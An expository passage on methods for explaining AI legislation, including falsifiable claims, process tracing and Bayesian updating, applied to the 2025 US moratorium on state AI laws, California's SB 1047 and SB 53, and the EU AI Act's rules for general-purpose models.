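A Democratic president was the only factor that favoured all three outcomes (protest, new organisations and spending), and only in the formal model. The protest rate was about 76 per cent higher under a Democrat, with a wide margin of error. A positive mention in the State of the Union was associated with more protest, at least in the narrower model, and with fewer new organisations. The opposite signs that troubled Koopmans thus appeared within a single data set, because protest and the founding of organisations responded differently. Meyer and Minkoff concluded that researchers must always ask "political opportunity for what". The spending results are the most relevant to explaining a law, and none of the signals that activists responded to had a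 detectable effect on spending.

The test's 18 regressions estimated about a hundred coefficients from 31 years of data, so chance alone would make several look significant. Spending on one small advisory commission is also a narrow measure of civil rights policy. More seriously, Meyer and Minkoff explained a result that contradicted the theory only after seeing it. McAdam's account implies that more Black members of Congress should encourage protest, but each additional member was associated with about 15 per cent less protest. Meyer and Minkoff suggested that representation had made ordinary politics more attractive than protest. This may well be right, and it agrees with Eisinger's idea that protest is most common in partly open systems. But they drew the suggestion from these data, so it has to be tested on others.

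Meyer and Minkoff also thought testing opportunity explanations against alternatives was less important than learning how each variable relates to each outcome. That priority is reasonable for building a theory but wrong for explaining a particular law, where the reader mainly wants to know whether something else was responsible.

### Seven hypotheses out of seven

Paul Sabatier, who helped develop the rival advocacy coalition framework, made a similar complaint about Kingdon's multiple streams framework, objecting that it had few explicit hypotheses and that its terms were so loose that evidence could hardly contradict it. Herweg's conditions for when a stream is ripe fill some of this gap, but they help only if a stream could fail to meet them. In her version, the Commission's annual work programme can open a policy window, so a researcher can find a possible window within a year of any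 EU proposal.

Research on AI law has the problem too. *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union* (Justo-Hanani, 2022) drew seven hypotheses from three theories, which broadly concerned economic competition, institutions and the preferences of domestic actors, and marked all seven as confirmed. If each hypothesis had a 70 per cent chance of passing an honest test, and the tests were independent, all seven would pass about one time in twelve. The result suggests that the hypotheses had a better than 70 per cent chance of passing, or that the same few facts confirmed several of them.

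The study can fairly be defended, because three theories can all be right about one reform if they explain different parts of it. Competition might explain the Commission's interest in AI, for example, and institutions the kind of law it proposed. Justo-Hanani was also writing while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, so nobody could yet compare how well the theories explained the outcome. On this reading, the study usefully shows that all three theories are compatible with the proposal, but not which of them are needed to explain it.

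Competition could push the EU to regulate early, so that its rules become the world's, or lightly, so that its companies keep up. When the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in 2026, the Council tied the decision to reports on competitiveness. If competition explains both the Act and the delay, a stricter test would require the explanation to specify when competition pushes each way.

### Writing a claim that can fail

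A claim about why a measure passed or failed becomes refutable if its author does five things.

1. Define each variable without mentioning the outcome. "Elite division" could mean that a majority of the governing party's governors have publicly opposed the measure. It cannot mean enough division to sink the bill, because then every sunk bill confirms it.
2. Date the variable. Its value should come from before the decision, since politicians tend to describe their earlier positions in the light of the result.
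3. Name the source, such as a lobbying register, a signed letter or an official count of seats, so that someone who dislikes the explanation can look up the same value.
4. State which result the claim forbids. If the claim is only that adoption was likely, its author should say how likely. A failure is a serious embarrassment for someone who said 95 per cent and a minor one for someone who said 60.
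5. Name a rival explanation, and a piece of evidence or a result on which the two differ.

All this is best done before the outcome, but someone explaining an old law can still do most of it. They can base the definitions on documents written before the decision, then test the finished claim on a case they didn't use to develop it.

A variable can satisfy every step and still explain nothing because it is nearly the same as the outcome. For example, a count of senators who have promised to vote no is dated, public and refutable, but it is little more than the vote itself counted a few days early.

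### The moratorium as a worked example

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The bill then needed only a simple majority in the Senate, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explained before the Senate voted. Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. Under the Senate version, states that kept regulating AI would lose federal broadband funds. The blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as backers of the moratorium.

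A structural claim written at the end of that month might have been that when one party holds both chambers and the presidency, and its leaders support a provision in a bill that needs only a simple majority, the provision becomes law if the bill does. Anyone could check these conditions in the official seat totals, the leaders' public statements and the Senate's rules. The claim would be refuted only if the bill became law without the provision. An obvious rival explanation is that leaders cannot deliver the votes when prominent members of their own party outside Congress openly oppose them.

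The Senate struck the moratorium by 99 to 1 on 1 July, which is the result the claim ruled out. It then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, the House agreed by 218 to 214, and President Trump signed it on 4 July, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. General weakness in the majority does not explain the claim's failure well, because the same majority, under the same rules, enacted a large and contested bill and dropped this one part.

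The explanation is easy to repair. Elite division is one of McAdam's four dimensions, and the Republicans were divided, so one can say that the political environment had been unfavourable to the moratorium all along. If the provision had survived, one-party control would have explained that just as well.

The repaired version may still be true, because the division was visible before the vote. Obsolete had already described the moratorium as a "lightning rod" within the party and asked whether its sponsors had the votes. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Those 17 were a majority of Republican governors. A researcher who set the threshold at a majority of the party's governors in early June would have made a risky prediction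 and been right, but choosing it in July, when the number was known, would not have tested the explanation.

The blog post mentions another possible measure, the number of Republican senators against the moratorium, which had risen to four some weeks before the vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defections were enough to defeat the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it. This measure would have predicted the result correctly, but it falls into the trap described above. Governors do not vote in the Senate, so an explanation based on their opposition must still show how it influenced senators.

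The 99 votes are a bad measure of how strongly the Senate opposed the moratorium. Even its chief sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Senator Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote to keep it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). According to the blog post, policy analyst Neil Chilson explained the vote as a way to save face once the provision was certain to fail. If he is right, the margin mostly reflects how the leaders chose to handle the defeat, and explaining why 99 senators voted this way would not explain why the moratorium failed.

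### Five explanations after the vote

People who followed the fight explained the ban's defeat in several ways. Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban on state AI laws* attributed it to Republicans who had come to distrust large technology companies. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, said he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. The president's aides were split, according to Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025), partly because some feared the ban would stop states from protecting children on social media.

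Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) gave more weight to widespread opposition from governors, state legislators, unions, faith groups and more than 100 consumer and children's organisations. Cruz blamed the collapse of a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and performers' voices. He said it would have "passed easily" if she had not backed out.

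In the Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat in MIT Technology Review* (2025), the political scientist Baobao Zhang suggested that the administration may have been willing to give up the moratorium to pass the rest of the bill by Independence Day. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) emphasised discomfort with moving authority over AI from the states to Washington.

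All five are plausible, and several could be true together. They become more useful when each has to forbid something.

| Explanation | Result it forbids | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of technology companies split the Republicans | Congress overriding state AI laws on similar terms while the split lasts | Later attempts in the same Congress |
| A broad outside campaign won senators over | Senators holding the same positions before the campaign as after it | Dated statements and call records from May and June |
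| Blackburn left the compromise | Defeat even if she had stayed | The sponsors' private vote counts for 29 and 30 June |
| Leaders gave way to meet the 4 July deadline | Leaders giving up a similar provision when that deadline did not apply | Later attempts in the same Congress |
| Senators wanted to protect the states' authority | The same senators backing a later override of similar breadth | Their positions on the bills of 2026 |

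Blackburn's case also shows why a variable needs a date and a source. The GW Regulatory Studies Center wrote that she first supported the moratorium and then reversed course, whereas the Associated Press wrote that she had opposed it and tried to water it down. Both descriptions could fit a senator who negotiated a compromise and then rejected it. A researcher coding her as "pro" or "anti" would have to give the date and the statement the coding relies on.

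Even if Cruz was right about the Senate, the House would have had to accept the compromise too. The House passed the final bill by four votes, so two more Republican defections would have defeated it, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had already threatened to vote against it if the moratorium stayed in. Blackburn's decision may have settled the outcome on 30 June, but it was not necessarily the only obstacle to the moratorium.

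### Later attempts to override state laws

The next attempt came within months, when Republican leaders tried to put a federal override, which lawyers call preemption, into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. This setback did not test the claim about one-party control, because the defence bill, unlike the budget bill, in practice needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans had only 53. It weakened the deadline explanation, because 4 July had no bearing on the defence bill. It was consistent with the party-split explanation but gave it little support, since Democratic senators could have blocked the override even if Republicans had been united. It was also consistent with a simpler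 explanation, that Congress hardly ever passes anything about AI.

Transformer made a more specific claim, that preemption fails when its sponsors offer no meaningful federal standard in return. If that is right, Congress will not pass preemption without such a standard, and a bill that combines preemption with real federal duties would probably have a better chance. The more mundane rival explanation gives no reason to expect a difference between the two.

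Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, days after Scalise's concession. The order needed no votes, so it cannot refute a claim about divided legislators. It would have refuted a broader claim that the conservative opponents of preemption could stop the administration as well as Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

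The administration also applied pressure in the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law on safety plans and incident reports for developers of frontier models. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is some evidence against the view that Republican politicians will defend the states' authority over AI against Washington. In June Fiefia won a state Senate primary against a sitting Republican senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so his support for the bill seems not to have hurt him with Republican voters. The letter's effect is uncertain, since most bills fail even when the White House doesn't oppose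 them.

In Connecticut, the trade group CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reported. The two cases fit the claim that pressure against state AI laws works only under Republican control, but they cannot test it because they differ in who applied the pressure as well as in which party was in control.

The 2026 bills come closer to testing Transformer's claim, because they combine an override with federal duties. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year override in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone state laws that protect minors, general laws that also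 apply to AI, and rules for businesses that use AI. The bill has not reached a vote, but a vote on it in that form would have given us some evidence about whether federal duties make an override acceptable.

On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. Democrats had just won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte, the Republican co-author, has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

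The obvious explanation for the rewrite is the election, and it needs to be made refutable in the same way as the claim about the moratorium. The variable is party control of the House in the next Congress, the date is 3 November, and the source is the official results. The claim would be refuted if a Democratic House passed a bill that overrides stronger state laws. A rival explanation is that state lawmakers had already persuaded Trahan over the summer. Drafts from August to October could help distinguish the two. If one of them already had a floor, the election cannot explain why Trahan adopted it, although it may explain why she felt able to publish it without her co-author.

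The bill's outcome is still open. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, CCIA's president Matt Schruers and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center all agreed at a panel on 1 December that AI needs more oversight. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake" is not the objective and that companies want one consistent standard. That statement can be used to make an explanation based on industry's interests refutable. If the explanation is right, CCIA will not support a floor that lets each state add stricter rules, unless it gets something else it wants in exchange. Whoever proposes the explanation would have to name that something in advance.

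## Testing an explanation within one case

Different causes of a law tend to leave different traces in drafts, letters, minutes and dates. Political scientists call the search for these traces process tracing. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing*, define it as using evidence from inside a case to judge what caused its outcome. The political scientist Alexander George borrowed the term in 1979 from cognitive psychology, where it meant studying the steps by which people reach a decision.

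### From an explanation to its traces

A researcher first writes the explanation as a series of steps, then asks what evidence each step would have left. For example, if a report by Governor Newsom's expert group led him to sign SB 53, the group must have published its advice before the matching duties entered the bill. The bill's author or the governor's staff must have read the advice, and the text must have changed to match it more closely. Newsom must also have been unwilling to sign the same text without the report. Dates and documents can settle most of this, but evidence for the last step can only be indirect.

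The researcher then does the same for each rival explanation. Different causal chains can lead to the same outcome, so finding one complete chain does not rule out another.

Dowding's chapter "Process Tracing" describes a bias in this kind of work as "the honest detective's problem". Once the police have a prime suspect, it is efficient for them to look for evidence against that person, so they are less likely to find evidence against anyone else. Investigating two suspects helps, although the front-runner may still get more attention. Dowding also argues that one case can show whether a mechanism operated in that case, but not how the mechanism works in general. Evidence from Sacramento might show that expert advice changed Newsom's mind, but we would still learn little from it about other governors.

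### Four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by two properties. Evidence is certain if we should expect to find it when the explanation is true, and distinctive if we should not expect to find it when the explanation is false. Combining these properties gives four tests, illustrated here with the claim that a company persuaded a governor to veto a bill.

| Test | Certain? | Distinctive? | Example | Effect on the explanation |
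|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The company met the governor's staff that month | Slight support if found, slight doubt if missing |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The company opposed the bill before the veto | Little support if found, close to fatal if missing |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | An aide's email tells the company that its objections decided the matter | Strong support if found, little harm if missing |
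| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Full minutes of the meeting at which the governor decided and gave reasons | Confirms it if the minutes match, refutes it if they do not |

The names come from detective work. A suspect with an alibi fails a hoop test, but lacking an alibi does not prove guilt. A suspect caught holding a smoking gun is probably guilty, but most guilty people are never caught with one. Evidence seldom fits neatly into one category, and Dowding observes that even careful methodological articles leave readers to work out which evidence belongs to which test.

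The type of test also depends on the rival explanation. A company's opposition to a bill barely separates the lobbying explanation from the explanation that the governor disliked the bill anyway, since companies oppose many bills that governors dislike. The same opposition would be much stronger evidence against the explanation that industry wanted the bill.

### How far evidence should change the odds

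Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, replaces the four categories with a sliding scale. For two explanations, A and B, and a piece of evidence E:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or how many times more probable A is than B once we know E. The first term on the right is the prior odds, the same ratio before we knew E. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is. If A and B are equally probable at first and the evidence is three times as probable under A, the odds become three to one in favor of A. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the odds do not change, however striking the evidence looks.

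In an appendix to the book he edited with Checkel, Andrew Bennett applies the rule to Nina Tannenwald's study of why American leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Tannenwald's explanation is a moral taboo, and Bennett gives it a starting probability of 40 per cent. He then considers two pieces of evidence.

Looking for officials who raised moral objections in meetings is a hoop test. Bennett puts the probability of such objections at 90 per cent if the taboo was decisive and 70 per cent if it was not, since leaders may cite morality when they really fear retaliation. Finding them raises the probability of the taboo explanation only to 46 per cent, while not finding them cuts it to 18. Looking for advocates of nuclear use who complained that moral norms constrained them is a smoking-gun test. Bennett puts the probability of such complaints at 20 per cent if the explanation is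 true and 5 per cent if it is false. Finding them raises the probability of the explanation to 73 per cent, while not finding them lowers it only to 36. The complaints are much less likely to turn up than the objections, but they are stronger evidence when found because their likelihood ratio is 4, compared with about 1.3 for the objections.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, argue that researchers should drop the four tests and estimate likelihood ratios directly. They also correct Bennett's comparison of the taboo with "not the taboo", which lumps together two rival explanations, nuclear deterrence and the weapons' lack of military use. How probable a piece of evidence is if an explanation is false depends on what is true instead. For example, if a murder suspect is innocent, his glove is fairly likely to be found at the crime scene if a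 bitter ex-spouse is framing him, but very unlikely if the killer was a stranger.

They give two further rules that matter for AI laws. The researcher should treat testimony as evidence that a person said something, because the same statement can be sincere under one explanation and convenient under another. The researcher should also judge each piece of connected evidence in light of the pieces already counted. If a newspaper story and an interview repeat the same account, they may have one origin, and then the second adds little.

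Fairfield and Charman express likelihood ratios in decibels by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels, which they suggest as the level for decisive evidence. Bennett's smoking gun is only 6 decibels. The statistician I. J. Good thought that people cannot reliably judge differences smaller than about one decibel.

### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other

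SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to build in the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors every year from 2026, and they would have faced penalties tied to the cost of training if a violation led to serious harm. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, relies on lighter duties of disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

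Five explanations of the change are worth testing. To make them compete, each has to say what Newsom would have done otherwise.

- Lighter duties: he would have signed a bill like SB 53 in 2024 if Wiener had sent him one.
- The expert group: he would have vetoed the same text without advice from experts he had chosen.
- Industry positions: he would have vetoed it if the leading developers had still been against it.
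- The failed moratorium: he would have vetoed it if Congress had not tried to bar state AI laws.
- National ambitions: he would have vetoed it if a reputation for regulating AI had not become useful to a possible presidential candidate.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and computing power instead of the risks of their use, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He said that regulation should rest on empirical evidence, and on the same day announced that leading academics would help him develop it. SB 53 also defines a frontier model by computing power, with the same threshold. The simplest explanation, that Newsom signed it because Wiener had removed the flaw he named in SB 1047, therefore fails a hoop test.

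Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, gives reasons to expect such a mismatch. Politicians often have strategic reasons to take positions that differ from their beliefs, and the same choice may serve the public, one industry or a career. Jacobs advises studying the sequence of events and the flow of information over a longer period, as well as the moment of decision and the reasons people gave for it. For example, less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom told a Salesforce conference that he worried about a chilling effect on AI development, particularly open-source work, a concern that is less prominent in his veto message.

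The sequence in 2025 is more informative. The version of SB 53 that Wiener presented early in the year covered whistleblowers and a public computing project, the least disputed parts of SB 1047. On 17 June the governor's group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, published its final report, which favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification. On 9 July Wiener added the duties to publish safety documents and report incidents, and announced that he was following the group's recommendations. The enacted text also includes praise for the group's principles. The explanation based on the group's influence therefore passes its hoop test, which it would have failed if the duties had been in the bill from the start.

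Legislators later removed yearly audits from SB 53, which departs from the spirit of the group's advice and fits the lighter-duties and industry explanations better. But the group didn't ask for compulsory audits, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

Timing provides little support for the moratorium explanation. The Senate rejected the moratorium on 1 July, eight days before Wiener's amendments, but the group's report had come out two weeks before the vote, and either could have prompted the amendments. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint in the absence of federal standards, which fits both the moratorium explanation and the one based on his ambitions. However, he had already written in his 2024 veto message that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. His ambitions were known in 2024 too, so the explanation based on them needs evidence that their effect on AI policy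 changed.

Company letters are mixed evidence for the industry explanation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. A year later it took a milder position, asking Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already met federal or European commitments. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, but it had already told Newsom in August 2024 that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, so its position changed less than the endorsement suggests. Trade groups including the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress still lobbied against SB 53. California's lobbying filings provide only straw-in-the-wind evidence because, unlike Colorado's, they list the bills a client lobbied on and its total spending but not which side it took.

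The table puts illustrative numbers on these judgements. Each number is a guess at how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, given the evidence in the rows above. Each explanation starts with a probability of 20 per cent.

| Evidence | Closest test | Lighter duties | Expert group | Industry | Moratorium | Ambitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 has no release ban or shutdown duty | Hoop for lighter duties | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
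| Main duties entered after the group's report, and Wiener credited it | Hoop for expert group | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Legislators removed the audits | Straw in the wind | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic in favour, trade groups still opposed | Hoop for industry, mostly failed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Signing statement calls the law a blueprint while federal standards are lacking | Straw in the wind | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
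| Result | | 33% | 40% | 11% | 7% | 8% |

The result for lighter duties is the product of its column (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.030) divided by the total of the five products, 0.091. The expert group has the highest result, but it exceeds lighter duties by a ratio of only 1.2, or 0.7 decibels. By Good's standard, that difference is too small for anyone to judge.

Other reasonable numbers change the order. Wiener needed the governor's signature, so he had good reason to credit the governor's own experts whatever Newsom actually thought. The first alternative below raises the second row to 0.6 for lighter duties and 0.5 for the last three explanations. The second assumes that the expert group's advice had no bearing on audits, and raises the group's figure in the third row to 0.7. The third starts with a 50 per cent probability that ambition was the cause and divides the rest equally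 among the other explanations.

| Assumptions | Lighter duties | Expert group | Industry | Moratorium | Ambitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 33% | 40% | 11% | 7% | 8% |
| Wiener would probably have credited the group anyway | 38% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 12% |
| The group's advice had no bearing on audits | 26% | 53% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Reader starts at 50% for ambitions | 27% | 32% | 9% | 6% | 27% |

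The probability of the expert-group explanation ends between 23 and 53 per cent, depending on the version, so we cannot tell from this evidence whether it is more likely than the lighter-duties explanation. But the explanations based on industry positions, the moratorium and Newsom's ambitions become less probable in every version. A reader who starts half convinced that Newsom was thinking of the presidency should end up much less convinced.

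The two leading explanations may also be linked. If the group's report led Wiener to write lighter duties, and those duties won the signature, the group mattered through its effect on the text. The calculation distinguishes the explanations only by whether Newsom would have signed the same text without the report. The best evidence on that would be the enrolled bill reports, in which state departments advise the governor on whether to sign, or messages between his office and Wiener's from before June 2025. A message from early 2025 in which the governor's office offered to sign a bill with these duties would nearly settle the question in favour of lighter duties.

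### Whether the numbers help

*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) challenges four claims supporters make for the Bayesian method: that it allows causal conclusions from research that goes back and forth between theory and evidence, that the order of the evidence does not matter, that it fully addresses rival explanations, and that it prevents ad hoc hypotheses and confirmation bias. Zaks accepts that the method is a useful framework for going back and forth, but concludes that it currently adds more bias than it corrects in many respects, and that learning it takes time away from other work.

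Every percentage in the calculation above rests on guesses by someone who already knew the result, even though the figures look like measurements. The calculation also assumes that one of the five explanations is right. If the real reason is missing from the list, the percentages will still add up to 100, and the least bad candidate will look probable.

In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) view the method much more favourably and attribute many of the doubts to unclear points, such as what it means for explanations to be mutually exclusive. Explanations can be mutually exclusive even if two causes are both at work, as long as each explanation states how the causes combine. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman, Bennett (2022) adds that the method makes explicit the judgements that researchers have to make anyway. For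 example, a researcher who calls the working group's report "clearly decisive" is also guessing a likelihood ratio, but not stating it.

Fairfield and Charman concede that using numbers in qualitative research involves a lot of arbitrariness. They argue that two rational people with the same information should in principle assign the same probabilities, but that some subjectivity is inevitable in practice. They suggest reporting likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own priors, or repeating the calculation with several priors. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, the appendix to their article, does this for a 2005 Chilean tax reform, testing Fairfield's explanation against three rivals with six pieces of evidence.

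Dowding argues that without a systematic way of measuring how much different kinds of evidence should count, the Bayesian language is only a metaphor for good case-study work. He seems right about the exact percentages, but numbers still help locate a disagreement. In the California case, anyone who thinks lighter duties explain the outcome better than the expert group does can point to the second row of the table and say what Wiener would have done without the group. Two people arguing in prose about whether the report "mattered" could easily miss that they disagree about Wiener and not about Newsom. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence is taken in, if each piece is judged in light of the others. Zaks's objection is a reasonable warning that people may not manage this.

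### The softening of the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became milder during the last months of negotiation on the AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed strict duties for all "foundation models", its term for powerful general-purpose models, with no exemption for open-source ones. Under the agreement of 9 December 2023, most models have only transparency duties, and stricter duties apply above a threshold of computing power. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some requirements.

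In *通用人工智能监管决策研究*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, 王 (2025) used process tracing to explain the change and attributed it to small European AI firms, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The evidence comes from successive drafts, position papers, meeting records and press reports from June 2022 to December 2023.

In 王's account, large American companies lobbied hard and achieved little. Members of the European Parliament registered 67 meetings on the Act in March 2023, the busiest month, yet Parliament's text in June was stricter than before. The small firms then became active. Mistral was founded in April 2023, and the former French digital minister Cédric O was a shareholder and its head of public affairs. Its leaders attended a dinner with President Macron. Aleph Alpha met members of the German government 12 times between June and November, and its founder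 attended a cabinet meeting.

On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and ten days later they proposed codes of conduct instead. The Commission then offered a compromise with a very high computing threshold, and the negotiators settled on a lower one, 10^25 operations, in December. (王 describes this as a speed, but the Act counts the total used in training.)

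王 proposes three reasons for the small firms' success: privileged access to their governments, a different lobbying strategy, and greater credibility. The thesis rejects the second, because small and large firms both argued that strict rules would harm European competitiveness. It supports the first and, on indirect evidence, the third. But all three would explain why the small firms succeeded, and testing them does not show whether they did. 王 also acknowledges that EU limits on access to documents left gaps in the causal chain and left the way the firms' influence worked largely unverified.

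The evidence for the three governments' influence is stronger than the evidence for the firms'. The governments' opposition came immediately before the concession and threatened to stop the Act from passing. The Commission's compromise also included model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities and limits, which the three governments had proposed. Such borrowed details can be close to a smoking gun, but this one is less distinctive because AI developers had already published model cards for years.

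It is harder to establish whether the firms changed the governments' positions. If they did, frequent meetings are almost certain, but a government that had already decided to build up national AI companies would also invite them in. With illustrative probabilities of 0.9 for meetings in the first case and 0.7 in the second, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which makes the meetings roughly as informative as Bennett's hoop test. German ministers also discussed Aleph Alpha's arguments one by one. This adds some support, but it is evidence that they listened, not that they changed their minds.

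*Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, traces the governments' positions to older causes. In this account, France favoured European "champions" because of its centralised state and its wish for strategic autonomy, while Germany was more cautious about risk because of its form of capitalism and its federal system. Disputes between the two over general-purpose models and biometric surveillance then produced the tiered rules.

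This explanation does not easily account for the two governments signing the same paper in November 2023. It also fits poorly with France's record, because the Council text that France drafted as president in June 2022 was stricter on general-purpose AI than earlier versions. Mistral was founded in the 17 months between the two texts, while national traditions did not change. That favours 王, though only modestly, since a country holding the presidency drafts compromises for all the member states and may not be stating its own view. ChatGPT also appeared in the interval and gave every government a new reason to want a domestic competitor.

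王 probably dismisses the large companies too quickly. On 13 October 2023 Microsoft proposed a computing threshold above which models would face stricter duties. It accepted technical documentation and objected mainly to publishing summaries of copyrighted training data. The December agreement includes the threshold, the two tiers and the documentation, but also a duty to summarise training data. On these points it is closer to Microsoft's position than to the three governments' demand for no binding rules. The match undermines the claim that large firms failed and small ones succeeded, though it does not prove influence, because Parliament's negotiators had discussed tiers in April.

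The evidence that large firms had little access to national governments is also thin, because it rests on a lack of public records. The two groups of companies were not clearly separate either. In February 2024 Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral, and the following month the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the start-ups had worked with big technology companies to weaken the Act.

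Factors other than lobbying can explain part of the softening. 王 measures the change from Parliament's text, which was one side's opening position, and a deal with the Council would probably have been milder anyway. In December 2022, four months before Mistral existed, the Council had already left the details of its own rules for general-purpose AI to later legislation. Time was also short, because Spain's presidency of the Council ended in December 2023 and a European election was due in June 2024. Any group of large countries willing to delay therefore had considerable power.

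The case lacks evidence of what French and German officials wanted before the summer of 2023. If ministry papers from that spring show that officials already opposed binding rules for foundation models, the firms cannot have caused the opposition, though they may have strengthened it. If the papers show that officials supported such rules and changed their position after the meetings, 王's explanation would become much more probable. Some of this material may be obtainable, since a German freedom-of-information site has already published the submissions that Aleph Alpha sent to the economics ministry.

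## Comparing jurisdictions

Process tracing can show that a cause had an effect in one case, but not whether the same cause was present in places where a similar law failed. To learn that, a researcher has to compare jurisdictions. Most people who compare AI laws rely, often without realising it, on two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843).

### Mill's methods

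In the method of agreement, the researcher compares cases that had the same outcome and looks for what they have in common. A condition that one of them lacked cannot have been necessary, so the researcher rules it out. In the method of difference, the researcher compares a case where the outcome occurred with a similar case where it did not. A condition present in both cannot have been enough to produce the outcome, so the researcher rules out the shared conditions and examines the differences.

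Mill doubted that either method would work on whole countries. No two nations are alike in everything except, say, their trade policy. The same effect can also have different causes in different places. If a scandal produced one AI law and an industrial strategy produced another, the method of agreement will rule out both causes.

In 1970 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune turned similar ideas into advice on choosing cases. In a most similar design, the cases are alike in many ways but have different outcomes, so the features they share cannot explain the difference. South Korea and Japan would suit a study of why Korea's AI law puts duties on companies and Japan's hardly does. In a most different design, unlike cases have the same outcome, so the features on which they differ cannot explain it. The EU and Vietnam, a one-party state that passed an AI law in December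 2025, would suit a study of why governments want an economy-wide AI law.

### Why the failures belong in the comparison

In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed that studying only successes can mislead researchers. Scholars had looked at a few fast-growing economies, including South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and concluded that repressing unions helped poor countries grow. Geddes examined a much larger set of developing countries and found hardly any relationship between repression and growth.

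Writers on AI law can easily make the mistake of looking only at countries that have passed such laws. PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different* covers four laws, in Japan, South Korea, Vietnam and Taiwan. Canada has no comprehensive AI law, though its government is just as eager to build a domestic industry. It launched a national AI strategy in June 2026 with an initial $2.7 billion and plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). A reader who knew only adopters like the four in Asia might conclude that governments pass AI laws when they are eager to build a domestic industry, and would miss Canada as a counterexample.

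Studying only the jurisdictions that adopted a measure is enough to test a claim that some condition is necessary for adoption, because a single adopter without that condition refutes the claim.

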